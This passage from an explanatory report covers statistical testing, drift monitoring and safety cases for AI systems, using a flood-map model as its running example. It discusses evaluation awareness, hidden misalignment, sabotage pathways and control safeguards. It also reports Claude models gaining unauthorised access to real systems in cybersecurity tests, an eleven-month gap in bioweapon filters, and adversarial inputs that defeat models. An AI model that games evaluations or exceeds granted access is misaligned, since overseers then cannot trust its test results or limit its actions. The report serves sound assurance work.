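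Software engineers call the mix of inputs in real use the *operational profile*. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) distinguishes operational testing, which samples cases from this profile, from directed testing, which looks for bugs and usually ignores the profile. If the agency's testers pick 299 difficult-looking photographs, they may learn a lot about the model's weaknesses, but they can't use the formula to put a limit on its miss rate.

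Testers can sometimes correct for a test whose mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. Suppose the model misses 0.5% of blocked stretches by day and 4% by night, and 10% of the test photographs come from night flights. The overall miss rate in the test is 0.85%. If 40% of the engineers' photographs come from night flights, the model's miss rate in use will be 1.9%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes dividing the domain into classes, estimating how often each occurs in use, and weighting the test results to match. This corrects only for differences that testers have identified and whose frequency they can estimate.

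Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, think this problem can't be solved for most image models. Dataset builders usually collect whatever pictures are easy to find until they fill a quota, such as a certain number of pictures of each object. The result is not a random sample, so error margins that assume random sampling are unreliable however large the dataset is. They recommend judging how a model reaches its decisions instead. Their criticism of ready-made test sets is sound, but they accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if X-rays change little from year to year. Similarly, once the flood agency's model is in use, the agency can draw a random sample from the photographs it has actually processed, which it could not do before release.

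*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats a model's reliability as different for each user, because users differ in the mix of inputs they give it. If an assistant fails on 1% of summaries and 10% of route questions, someone whose requests are 90% summaries and 10% route questions sees a failure rate of 1.9%. Someone with the reverse mix sees 9.1%, so a single figure from the developer may be wrong for both users.

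The formula also assumes independent tests. Several photographs of one valley share the same light and the same mud, so a model that misses one flooded road there will probably miss the next. Salako and Zhao use a model of such clustering in which x is the overall failure rate and λ is the probability that one failure follows another. The chance of n tests without a failure is then

(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

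If λ = x, failures are independent and this reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. Suppose a flood model has a miss rate of 1% and λ = 0.5, so that half of its misses are immediately followed by another. It has a 22% chance of getting through 299 tests without a miss, compared with 5% if failures were independent, and the tester would need 591 tests to bring that chance back down to 5%. If λ = 1, the chance is 99% however long the test runs, because the model either misses every time or never misses.

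Nobody knows λ in advance. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs of an assessor who gives clustering a 5% probability. As tests without failure accumulated, this worst-case confidence rose, peaked and then fell towards zero, because a very long perfect record could also have other explanations, such as tests that are too easy or a checker who overlooks failures. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, also warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal. These are worst cases, and testers can guard against them by spreading the photographs over many valleys and dates, and by adding known errors to see whether the checkers notice.

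The checkers' accuracy matters because the formula assumes that they notice every failure. If the people who label the photographs overlook a fifth of the model's misses, 299 results with no recorded misses only give an upper bound of 1.25% on the true miss rate.

### When an adversary chooses the inputs

Random tests estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an enemy needs only one input that causes a failure and a way to supply it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) formally distinguishes ordinary verification, which looks for any input on which a program fails, from reliability estimation, which measures the probability that an input from real use will cause a failure. Finding one failing input proves that the program can fail but gives no information about that probability.

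Suppose the flood model fails whenever a grey tarpaulin covers the water, which happens by accident in one photograph in a million. A test of 30,000 random photographs, enough for the strictest SIL, has only a 3% chance of including such a case. The model passes, correctly, because its failure rate on random photographs is tiny. If the enemy then lays tarpaulins on every flooded road along the engineers' route, the model fails each time, because the photographs no longer come from the distribution the test sampled.

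The engineers need to know the worst result an enemy could cause with the means available. Random tests estimate an average, so more of them would hardly help, and the engineers need testers who actively search for failures. In an example from Ladkin, a developer assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

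### Changes in the inputs and changes in the right answers

Even without an enemy, the conditions of use drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate kinds of drift by what stays fixed. Write x for a photograph and y for the true state of the road. The probability of seeing the two together splits into two factors:

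P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

*Covariate shift* is a change only in P(x), the distribution of photographs, as when silt turned the floodwater brown. *Concept drift* is a change only in P(y | x), the probability that each answer is right for a given photograph. For example, if the floodwater slowly washes away the roadbed, a stretch under 20 centimetres of brown water in the first week may be under 60 centimetres in the second and look identical from the air.

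Photographs without known answers are samples from P(x) only. If P(x) stays the same and P(y | x) changes, the old and new photographs have the same distribution, and so do the model's outputs, which depend only on the photographs. No calculation on the photographs and outputs can then tell the two weeks apart, however many pictures there are, so somebody has to measure the water to detect the change.

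In special cases an extra assumption can stand in for the missing answers. Dolin and colleagues also describe *label shift*, in which the share of each right answer changes but blocked roads still look like blocked roads. Suppose the model finds 99% of blocked stretches and wrongly blocks 5% of open ones, and after more rain it marks 42.6% of all stretches as blocked. If q is the true share, then

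0.99q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.426

so q = 40%, up from 20% when the agency wrote its specification. The agency learns this without a single new measurement, and it is bad news. The model is as good as before on each kind of road, but more of the stretches marked open are now under water. A convoy with a route of 20 such stretches meets deep water about 13% of the time instead of 5%. If the look of blocked roads has changed as well, the calculation is wrong, and the photographs alone may not reveal it.

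Monitors meant to detect a loss of accuracy without labels all rely on some assumption of this kind. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* notes that they typically rely on a hard-to-check assumption about how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) says that such methods can flag a possible change in performance but cannot measure its size without labels.

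### Looking at the error rate every day

Suppose the agency now checks 20 of the model's outputs a day, chosen at random, against the true state of the road. Normally 2% are wrong. The agency wants to notice if the rate rises to 5%, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real rise. The usual approximation for the number of labels is

n ≈ [1.645 · √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 · √(0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 190

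where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the standard normal curve that leave 5% and 20% of it above them. At 20 labels a day, this takes ten days. In practice the coordinator could wait for 200 outputs and raise the alarm if eight or more are wrong. An exact calculation gives a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and a detection rate of 79%.

Ten days is a long time for a system meant for the first two weeks after a flood. To detect the same rise in two days, the agency would have to check 95 outputs a day. To detect a rise from 2% to 3%, it would have to check about 1,400 outputs, which would take 70 days at the original pace. The specification should therefore state how large a rise matters and how quickly it must be found, along with the pass mark.

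Few coordinators would wait ten days before checking the results. Suppose they count all the errors so far each evening, and raise the alarm if a model with a 2% error rate would make at least that many less than 5% of the time. Each check has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one over ten days is about 11%, and it approaches certainty as monitoring continues. If they instead judge each day's 20 outputs separately and raise the alarm at two or more errors, the probability of a false alarm is 6% a day and 46% over ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

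Sequential tests solve this by making the evidence work like money in a bet. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) applies this idea, called testing by betting, to deployed models. In the flood example, the coordinator starts with 1 unit of imaginary capital and bets that the error rate has risen to 5%. After each wrong output the capital is multiplied by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and after each correct one by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97. If the error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is

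0.02 × (0.05/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the game is fair, and the capital stays at 1 on average. The coordinator raises the alarm if it ever reaches 20. With a healthy model this can happen at most 5% of the time, because if it happened more often, a player who stopped at 20 would come out ahead on average in a fair game. This result is Ville's inequality. It holds at every look, so the coordinator may check after each output and stop whenever they like.

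The drawback is that the betting test needs somewhat more errors to raise an alarm: ten after 200 outputs, compared with eight for the fixed test. If the error rate is 5% from the start, the betting test takes about ten days on average to raise an alarm, much like the fixed test. If the rate jumps to 10%, it takes about three days, and the coordinator doesn't have to know in advance which will happen.

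If the model works well for months and then gets worse, the bet loses money during the good months and has to win it all back before it can raise an alarm. Designers therefore let the bet restart, as in *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors models that predict whether borrowers will repay. Restarting weakens the guarantee, which then covers the average time between false alarms rather than the chance of ever having one. To guarantee an average of at least a year between false alarms, at 20 labels a day, the agency could raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 7,300, and would then need about four weeks to notice a rise to 5%. The loan monitor's result also does not depend on the overall level of defaults, a feature the flood agency might want. A recession that makes more borrowers default does not by itself count against a model that still picks out the riskier ones.

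### Getting more from each label

Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals treat monitoring as a series of formal tests. The hospital first checks whether the data have changed, and if so, whether performance has dropped by more than a stated margin or below a fixed minimum. It then looks for the patients most affected, since a stable average can hide a serious decline in one group. Because labels are the main expense, they suggest reducing the number needed by choosing carefully which cases to label, using substitutes for the true answer, and analyzing results as they arrive instead of waiting for a full sample.

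Testers who choose cases carefully usually label those where the model is unsure, or where they would learn most about a change. This can save effort, but it makes the raw results misleading. Suppose the flood model is unsure about 10% of its outputs and confident about the rest. The agency checks ten of each and finds two errors among the unsure outputs and none among the confident ones. The raw error rate is 10%, but weighting each group by its true share gives an estimate of 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0% = 2%. Having checked only ten confident outputs, the agency also knows very little about the group where an unexpected error would be most dangerous.

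Substitute labels approximate the true outcome and are easier to obtain. A hospital that wants to know which patients return within 90 days might use 30-day returns instead, or it might take diagnoses from billing codes. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes can be noisy and may get worse over time. They present several of these proposals as open problems, assume that cases within each period are independent, and do not cover language models.

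A more recent approach uses a second model as the substitute and then corrects its mistakes. Suppose a second model examines thousands of the flood model's outputs and judges 4% of them wrong. On 200 that people have also checked, it judges 3.5% wrong, but people find 5%. The corrected estimate is

4% + (5% − 3.5%) = 5.5%

This *prediction-powered* estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, provided the human labels are correct and come from a random sample. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, so it needs fewer human labels for the same precision. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with a careful choice of which cases to label, and weights the results so that the estimate is still right on average.

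*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* turns the estimate into a monitor that stays statistically valid however often it is checked. In one experiment, its developers gradually added noise to the pictures an image classifier had to label, and gave the monitor one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and one using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm. In another experiment, the developers gave a language model harder questions. Its error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the second model's help and 530 without it.

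The gain is modest, with a delay about 20% shorter in the first experiment and 12% shorter in the second. The developers also allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% in their standard settings, which many hospitals would find too high. In the language-model experiment, a stronger second model brought the average alarm forward, from step 509 with the weakest to step 450 with the strongest. Choosing cases cleverly may help less than hoped. *Who Drifted* (2026) cites a proof that, for prediction-powered estimates of an average, adapting the sampling to the model's uncertainty is no better in the long run than a fixed labelling budget.

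*Who Drifted* is mainly about another weakness of this approach, which is that the second model can change too. If an AI judge marks more of the chat assistant's replies as wrong this month, the assistant may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. A vendor might update both in the same week. The agency can tell which changed only if people keep checking some of the same replies, so it must keep paying for human labels even after the judge seems reliable.

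## Safety cases in civilian and military practice

The relief agency's drivers may be in danger even if the flood model misses no more than 1% of blocked stretches of road. Their safety also depends on how much of the region is under water, how planners use the map, and whether a driver who meets water can stop in time. A *safety case* combines these factors into one argument that the system is safe enough for the agency's purpose.

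### A small safety case for the flood map

A safety case starts with a *top claim*. The agency's could be that at most about one convoy in 20 will meet deep water on a road marked open, and that drivers who meet it will be able to turn back. The *context* limits this claim to the use and conditions the agency has written down, such as trained planners, daylight photographs and routes of up to 20 stretches. *Sub-claims* divide the top claim into statements small enough to check, and each needs *evidence*. A *defeater* is a reason a claim might be false. The people writing the case look for defeaters, then answer each one or record it as open.

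| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Live measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds 99% of blocked stretches and wrongly blocks at most 5% of open ones | A test on photographs from many valleys, with water depths measured on site | Floodwater of a colour missing from the test | Errors in a random sample of outputs |
| At most a fifth of all stretches are blocked | Records of earlier floods | A second storm | Share of stretches the model marks as blocked |
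| Planners use the map only for supply trucks, with fresh photographs | A trial with trained planners | Planners reuse an old map when drones cannot fly | Age of the map at each decision |
| Drivers see deep water in time and can turn round | Daylight driving drills | Late trucks arrive at dusk | Arrival times and drivers' reports |

The first two sub-claims together give the figure of one in 20, using the same arithmetic that set the agency's pass mark. If it rains again, the second sub-claim can fail even if the model stays as accurate as before. With a fifth of the stretches under water, the model should mark about 24% as blocked. If that share reaches 30%, more than a quarter of the stretches are probably under water and about 7% of convoys will meet flooding, so the top claim is false. The share could also have risen because the model had begun marking dry roads as blocked. Either way,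 one of the first two sub-claims has failed, so the agency can suspend the case at 30% and find out the reason afterwards.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram. In the most common style, Goal Structuring Notation, claims branch downwards until each branch ends in a reference to data or results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, insist that an argument must connect a claim to its evidence. They criticise a published AI template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is backed by evidence but no argument. In the flood case, a perfect score on photographs of 299 blocked stretches supports the first sub-claim only if somebody also explains why those photographs resemble the ones the system receives in use.

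### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Offshore oil and gas followed with regulations in 1992, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, and the railways in 1994. The regulator sets a goal, and the operator has to argue that its installation meets it. A prescriptive rule would instead fix, say, the thickness of a wall. The usual British goal is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator keeps adding protection until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, the relief agency could not stop at one convoy in 20 if a cheap depth gauge on the leading truck would prevent most of the remaining cases.

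The best-known definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which covers the safety of whole systems. It requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one use in one setting. A companion standard, 00-55, covers software and other programmable parts. By 2014, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. Some AI researchers have read the ministry's 1997 standards as requiring a single convincing case, after which "testing can stop". Feakins and colleagues think this is a misreading, because the ministry expects projects to keep reassessing a system until they retire it.

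Carmakers have written safety cases for parts that use machine learning, and UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering an entire self-driving vehicle. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, took up the idea in 2024. Clymer and colleagues proposed a framework for such cases that year, and the body now called the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Its researchers have since published sketches of safety cases based on two kinds of argument. In an *inability argument*, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harm, even if asked. In a *control argument*, the developer claims that safeguards around the model would stop the harm even if the model attempted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their safety policies.

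### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has most of the parts of a safety case. One chapter covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. There, the *Risk Report* concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low, and it supports this conclusion with eight claims.

The first four claims are about the models. Anthropic claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows about has a low expected harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's whole behaviour. It also expects little harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some circumstances. Two more claims concern safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for running a model. Anthropic thinks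 these are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or occasional misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if misalignment is hidden and pervasive. The last two claims are that the company has considered enough ways in which harm could arise, and that there is little risk of somebody deliberately building misalignment into a model.

Four lines of evidence support the claim about hidden pervasive misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is sound only if the four do not share a weakness. If each halved the odds of hidden misalignment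 and all were independent, together they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, several lines may fail at once, and all four together may lower the odds little more than one would alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that this problem, known as evaluation awareness, may be more common than it believes. It lists three other limitations: models may have stronger covert capabilities than they have shown, their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and some occasional misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than expected. The company has left all four of these defeaters open.

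Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in the previous report. It raised the rating because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments "likely still support" the old one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed, then scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious.

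According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the company published the risk report before reviewing the transcripts of another incident, which involved its model Mythos 5 in tests by the AI Security Institute. In September it was still planning to assess them. Publishing on schedule and admitting the omission is defensible, but a "low" rating is less well supported when potentially important evidence has not been reviewed.

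METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers had much greater access to company data for a separate chapter on AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

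### Assurance cases in American defence

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers use *assurance cases*, which can cover security and fitness for purpose as well as safety. They are one of 29 methods in the guidebook, which "is not a directive".

The department advises test teams to state their top claims and divide them until concrete evidence can support each part. It also advises them to record defeaters (reasons a claim might not hold) and to develop the case alongside the system, so that a weak branch of the argument can still lead to a design change. The department warns that large cases are time-consuming and hard to manage, and that it is difficult to judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Anthropic faces the same difficulty when it combines judgments such as "unlikely" and "somewhat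 unlikely".

According to the department, assurance cases help with 13 of the 15 challenges it lists for testing autonomous systems. Requirements are one of the two exceptions. The department says requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and a safety case can't fix this because its writers need to know what the system is for before they can state a top claim. The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, such as the flood map and, presumably, much of the Maven Smart System.

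*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes decision aids among the systems it covers. The team came from the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. The framework uses the same top claim for every system, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes, without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The claim covers effectiveness as well as safety. A flood map that marked every road as blocked would keep trucks out of the water, but it would not meet the claim because no food would arrive.

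The work has three phases. To *prepare*, the team describes the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse, and divides the top claim into sub-claims. It also decides what evidence will count, who will review it, and how to monitor the system later. To *establish* assurance, the team tests the system, analyses the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked, and repeats this until the responsible people accept the case. To *maintain* it, staff watch for drift and accidents, control changes to the software, and collect reports from operators. They reassess the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they discover an unanticipated risk. The system counts as assured only while it stays within its scope, remains effective and poses acceptable risks.

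Kapusta and colleagues want a single argument because separate offices can each approve a system that is dangerous as a whole. In one example, security testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks the reliability of a robot's mechanical parts. Neither notices that an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a specially designed pattern. Kapusta and colleagues also expect the framework to speed up fielding, because offices would stop repeating one another's tests.

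The framework does not set a level of acceptable risk, choose the test methods or assign responsibilities, and its developers acknowledge that it needs more detail for practical use. Reviewers who set a low standard could therefore accept a poor system even if the project had completed every step.

### The objection that these are not safety cases

Khlaaf and Myers West think it matters most who sets that standard. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. They take two terms from this work. *Risk tolerance* is how much risk a society will bear, and a *risk threshold* is the level above which somebody must act. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and the public and its institutions should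 decide how much to accept. He considered it a mark of autocratic societies for technical experts to make that decision.

On this view, a safety case shows that a particular system in a particular setting meets a limit that somebody else has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of reversing this order. Google DeepMind, for example, described a robustness target "set based on a safety case", which means the company's own argument determines the standard it has to meet.

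They also object that developers' safety cases aren't tied to a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness rules, and there is no general test for all vehicles. A promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" doesn't specify a setting, a number or even what counts as a catastrophe.

They also complain that developers skip hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. In a fault tree, for instance, engineers start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have replaced such methods with capability tests and loosely defined red-teaming. These may show whether a model can write malicious code or tries to deceive its users, but a system can also do harm while working exactly as its designers intended.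 If the flood map correctly shows that only one dirt road is open, every convoy will use it, and the road may collapse.

They think the borrowed vocabulary is dangerous in defence because officials who manage risk may read "safety case" and assume that a product meets military standards. Talk of an arms race with China adds pressure to accept it. They cite Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models. The task force chose broad capability evaluations over established defence methods, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experimentation.

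Feakins and colleagues share part of this criticism, though they want to improve developers' cases and keep the name. They mainly object that developers argue for safety mostly at release, citing tests that found no serious problem. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that firing birds into it is only one of many checks. An AI developer's case should likewise explain choices about training data and model design.

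People who write safety cases for general-purpose models reply that the classical method does not suit these models. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, argue that managers must consider more than a system's intended uses, since what a model can do depends on prompts, tools and connections to other software. They also concede that new safety practices may undermine established risk management. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that classical cases do not capture how generative systems change, and offers reusable templates for model updates and for tasks without known correct answers.

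An inability argument partly answers the complaint about missing uses. If a model cannot help anybody make a biological weapon, nobody needs to list the settings in which it might be asked to. But this argument works only while models are weak. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated: models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show a limit. When tests can't show that a model is unable to cause harm, developers have to rely on safeguards. Whether a safeguard works depends on where the model runs and who is using it, so developers again need to specify the setting.

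Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint about hazard analysis applies less to recent reports than to the company policies they criticised. In a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes eight pathways to harm, including hidden flaws in computer code, poisoned training data for later models, and sabotage of decisions in major governments. This is a hazard analysis of a kind, but it covers only harm that a misaligned model might cause, not harm from an aligned model that gives a planner bad advice.

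The critics have the better argument on thresholds. Developers can fairly answer that no legislature has set a numerical threshold and that there are no accident records for catastrophes that have not happened. Feakins and colleagues also point out that safety engineers accept qualitative arguments. Even so, Anthropic both rates the risk as "low" and decides whether low is good enough.

The reply that a model is general-purpose is also much weaker once a buyer has a definite use in mind, because the buyer can write a safety case for its own deployment and treat the developer's report as one piece of evidence. If the relief agency adds a chat assistant to its flood map, a report on catastrophic misalignment gives it very little evidence of how often the assistant will choose a flooded road.

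### Keeping a case current

Safety engineers have long complained that many safety cases become "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens after approval. A good structure makes a case easier to maintain because it shows which parts a change affects. If the vendor replaces the flood model, the agency loses the evidence for its first sub-claim and has to repeat that test. It can probably keep the flood records and the driving drills, but should check whether planners use the new map differently. A second storm would invalidate the flood records but not the test result.

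General-purpose models are harder to handle because a new release can affect almost every claim in a safety case at once. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has rules on the timing of risk reports and on outside review. The company published its first report under this policy in February 2026 and expects to issue a new one every three to six months. A schedule alone is not enough, because a company may release a model or suffer an incident between reports.

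A system's record in use can also strengthen its safety case. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence against common failures, but it provides little evidence about rare ones, or about a model that behaves badly only inside its developer's own systems.

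Staff must also monitor the safeguards. In August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of the classifiers meant to block help with known chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that contractors held 133 million chats with the bioweapon filters off. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it made its earlier assessment, and it later revised that rating. A daily count of conversations that bypassed the filters could have exposed the problem much sooner, without requiring any judgement about the model.

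### Evidence that safety cases improve decisions

Advocates of safety cases for AI usually point to their long use in dangerous industries. That history shows that engineers and regulators find safety cases workable. It is weaker evidence that the cases prevent accidents, because the same industries also have inspectors, technical standards and accident investigators, whose effects are hard to separate from those of the safety cases.

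A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, a type with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who compiled the case had missed the fire hazard and that a careful case would have prevented the loss. They had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and writing the case had become a paperwork exercise. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that arguing for a conclusion may distort AI developers' thinking, and would rather they concentrated on gathering evidence. Searching for defeaters is meant to counter this distortion, but it helps only if the people searching are willing to find them.

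Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried out a related process in which outsiders interview the people responsible for a system and grade both their working methods and the results. They applied it to a tool that labels business documents and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. The six experts they then interviewed gave encouraging assessments. The team did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, which they say would take long studies across several fields.

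Frontier developers' reports offer some evidence that a written argument helps outsiders find weak points. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The reviewers could explain that one piece of evidence, a survey on model use, showed little because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are poor at judging such effects. It is harder to tell whether such reports change decisions. Anthropic (2025) described its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 as "not currently load-bearing", because the model had not reached the capability level at which the company's policy would have required such a report.

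An experiment could measure part of the benefit of safety cases. Researchers could give one set of review boards a complete safety case and another set the same test results without the argument, after planting several serious flaws in both. They could then count how many flaws each board found and how many boards approved the system anyway.

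## Repeating controlled tests when the model or its use changes

When a vendor replaces the flood model, the relief agency has to repeat its tests. Software engineers call this *regression testing*, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that whatever worked before still works. Nobody can tell from a list of changes to an AI model which photographs the new version will get wrong, so the agency needs a procedure for finding errors before its drivers encounter them.

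### Testing a new version in steps

The agency starts by locking the version it uses. The locked version should include everything that affects the result, such as the probability above which the map shows a road as blocked, the chat assistant's instructions and the documents it searches. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends "pinning" the model version where the vendor allows it, so that the customer decides when to update. The Pentagon had this control over Claude because the model on its systems did not change until someone replaced it.

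Customers of an ordinary online service may have less control. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three faults in 2025 that affected Claude Sonnet 4 although its programming interface had not changed. One misrouted up to 16% of requests. An agency that rents such a service can send it the same few "canary" prompts every day and look for sudden changes in the replies.

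Next, the agency needs a protected test set that reflects its stated use, with daylight photographs from many valleys and water depths measured on site. The vendor must not train on these photographs, and it should not receive a score for every attempt. Suppose it tries 20 variants, each with a true accuracy of 92%, on 1,000 photographs and submits the one with the highest score. If the variants' errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 1.6 percentage points too high by luck.

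Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, advises organisations to validate new versions on a fixed test set and update the set when needed. An agency that adds photographs of brown floodwater to its test set, for example, should run the old version on them too. Otherwise it cannot tell whether a lower score for the new version is due to a worse model or to harder photographs.

If the new version passes, the agency runs it alongside the old one. Engineers call this *shadow deployment*. Both versions process every photograph, but planners see only the old version's map. Each stretch is either open or blocked, so when the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, and only their disagreements show which is more accurate. If they disagree on 150 of 5,000 stretches, the agency can send people to check those 150. If the new version is right on 90 of them and the old one on 60, the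 new version is more accurate by 30 stretches in 5,000, or 0.6 percentage points. To estimate how often both are wrong, the agency still has to check a random sample of the stretches where they agree.

A silent run cannot show how planners react to the new map. It is even less informative for a chat assistant, because users see only the old version's first reply and base their second question on it.

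The agency therefore releases the new version to a few users first, perhaps the planners in two of its 20 districts. It should choose the districts at random, or it may end up with the two easiest. It then compares the two versions on how often planners overrule the map and how often trucks turn back. If the results stay within limits set beforehand, it extends the release to half the districts and then to all of them. If not, it returns to the old version, which must still be installed and working. A small first stage reliably reveals only common problems. If one convoy in 20 meets deep water, a stage with 20 convoys has a 36% chance of showing no failure.

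An army can run the first stage during an exercise, where a wrong map does less damage. The Pentagon aims to adopt new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time for all these steps.

### An update that improves only the average

Suppose the protected set contains 1,000 images, 900 of ordinary roads and 100 of bridges, and the vendor offers an update.

| Images | Old version correct | New version correct |
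|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary roads | 828 (92.0%) | 855 (95.0%) |
| 100 bridges | 90 (90.0%) | 75 (75.0%) |
| All 1,000 | 918 (91.8%) | 930 (93.0%) |

With a single pass mark of 92%, the agency would reject the old version and accept the new one. But the update gets 27 more ordinary roads right and 15 more bridges wrong. If a mistake about a bridge is more than 27/15 = 1.8 times as harmful as one about an ordinary road, the update does more harm than good.

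Customers can't choose a pass mark from the average score, because they use the model for different purposes. Trucks can often drive around a flooded road, but a single bridge may carry every route to a village, so the agency should set a separate minimum for bridges, say 90%, and reject the update. Army engineers who carry their own bridging equipment might accept 70%. A town that only wants to estimate how many kilometres of road need cleaning could ignore bridges and install the update at once.

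The average also depends on the mix of photographs. If b is the share of photographs that show bridges, the old version's accuracy is 92 − 2b percent and the new version's is 95 − 20b percent. The new version is worse overall when bridges make up more than a sixth of the photographs, and planners may well request more photographs of bridges than of anything else.

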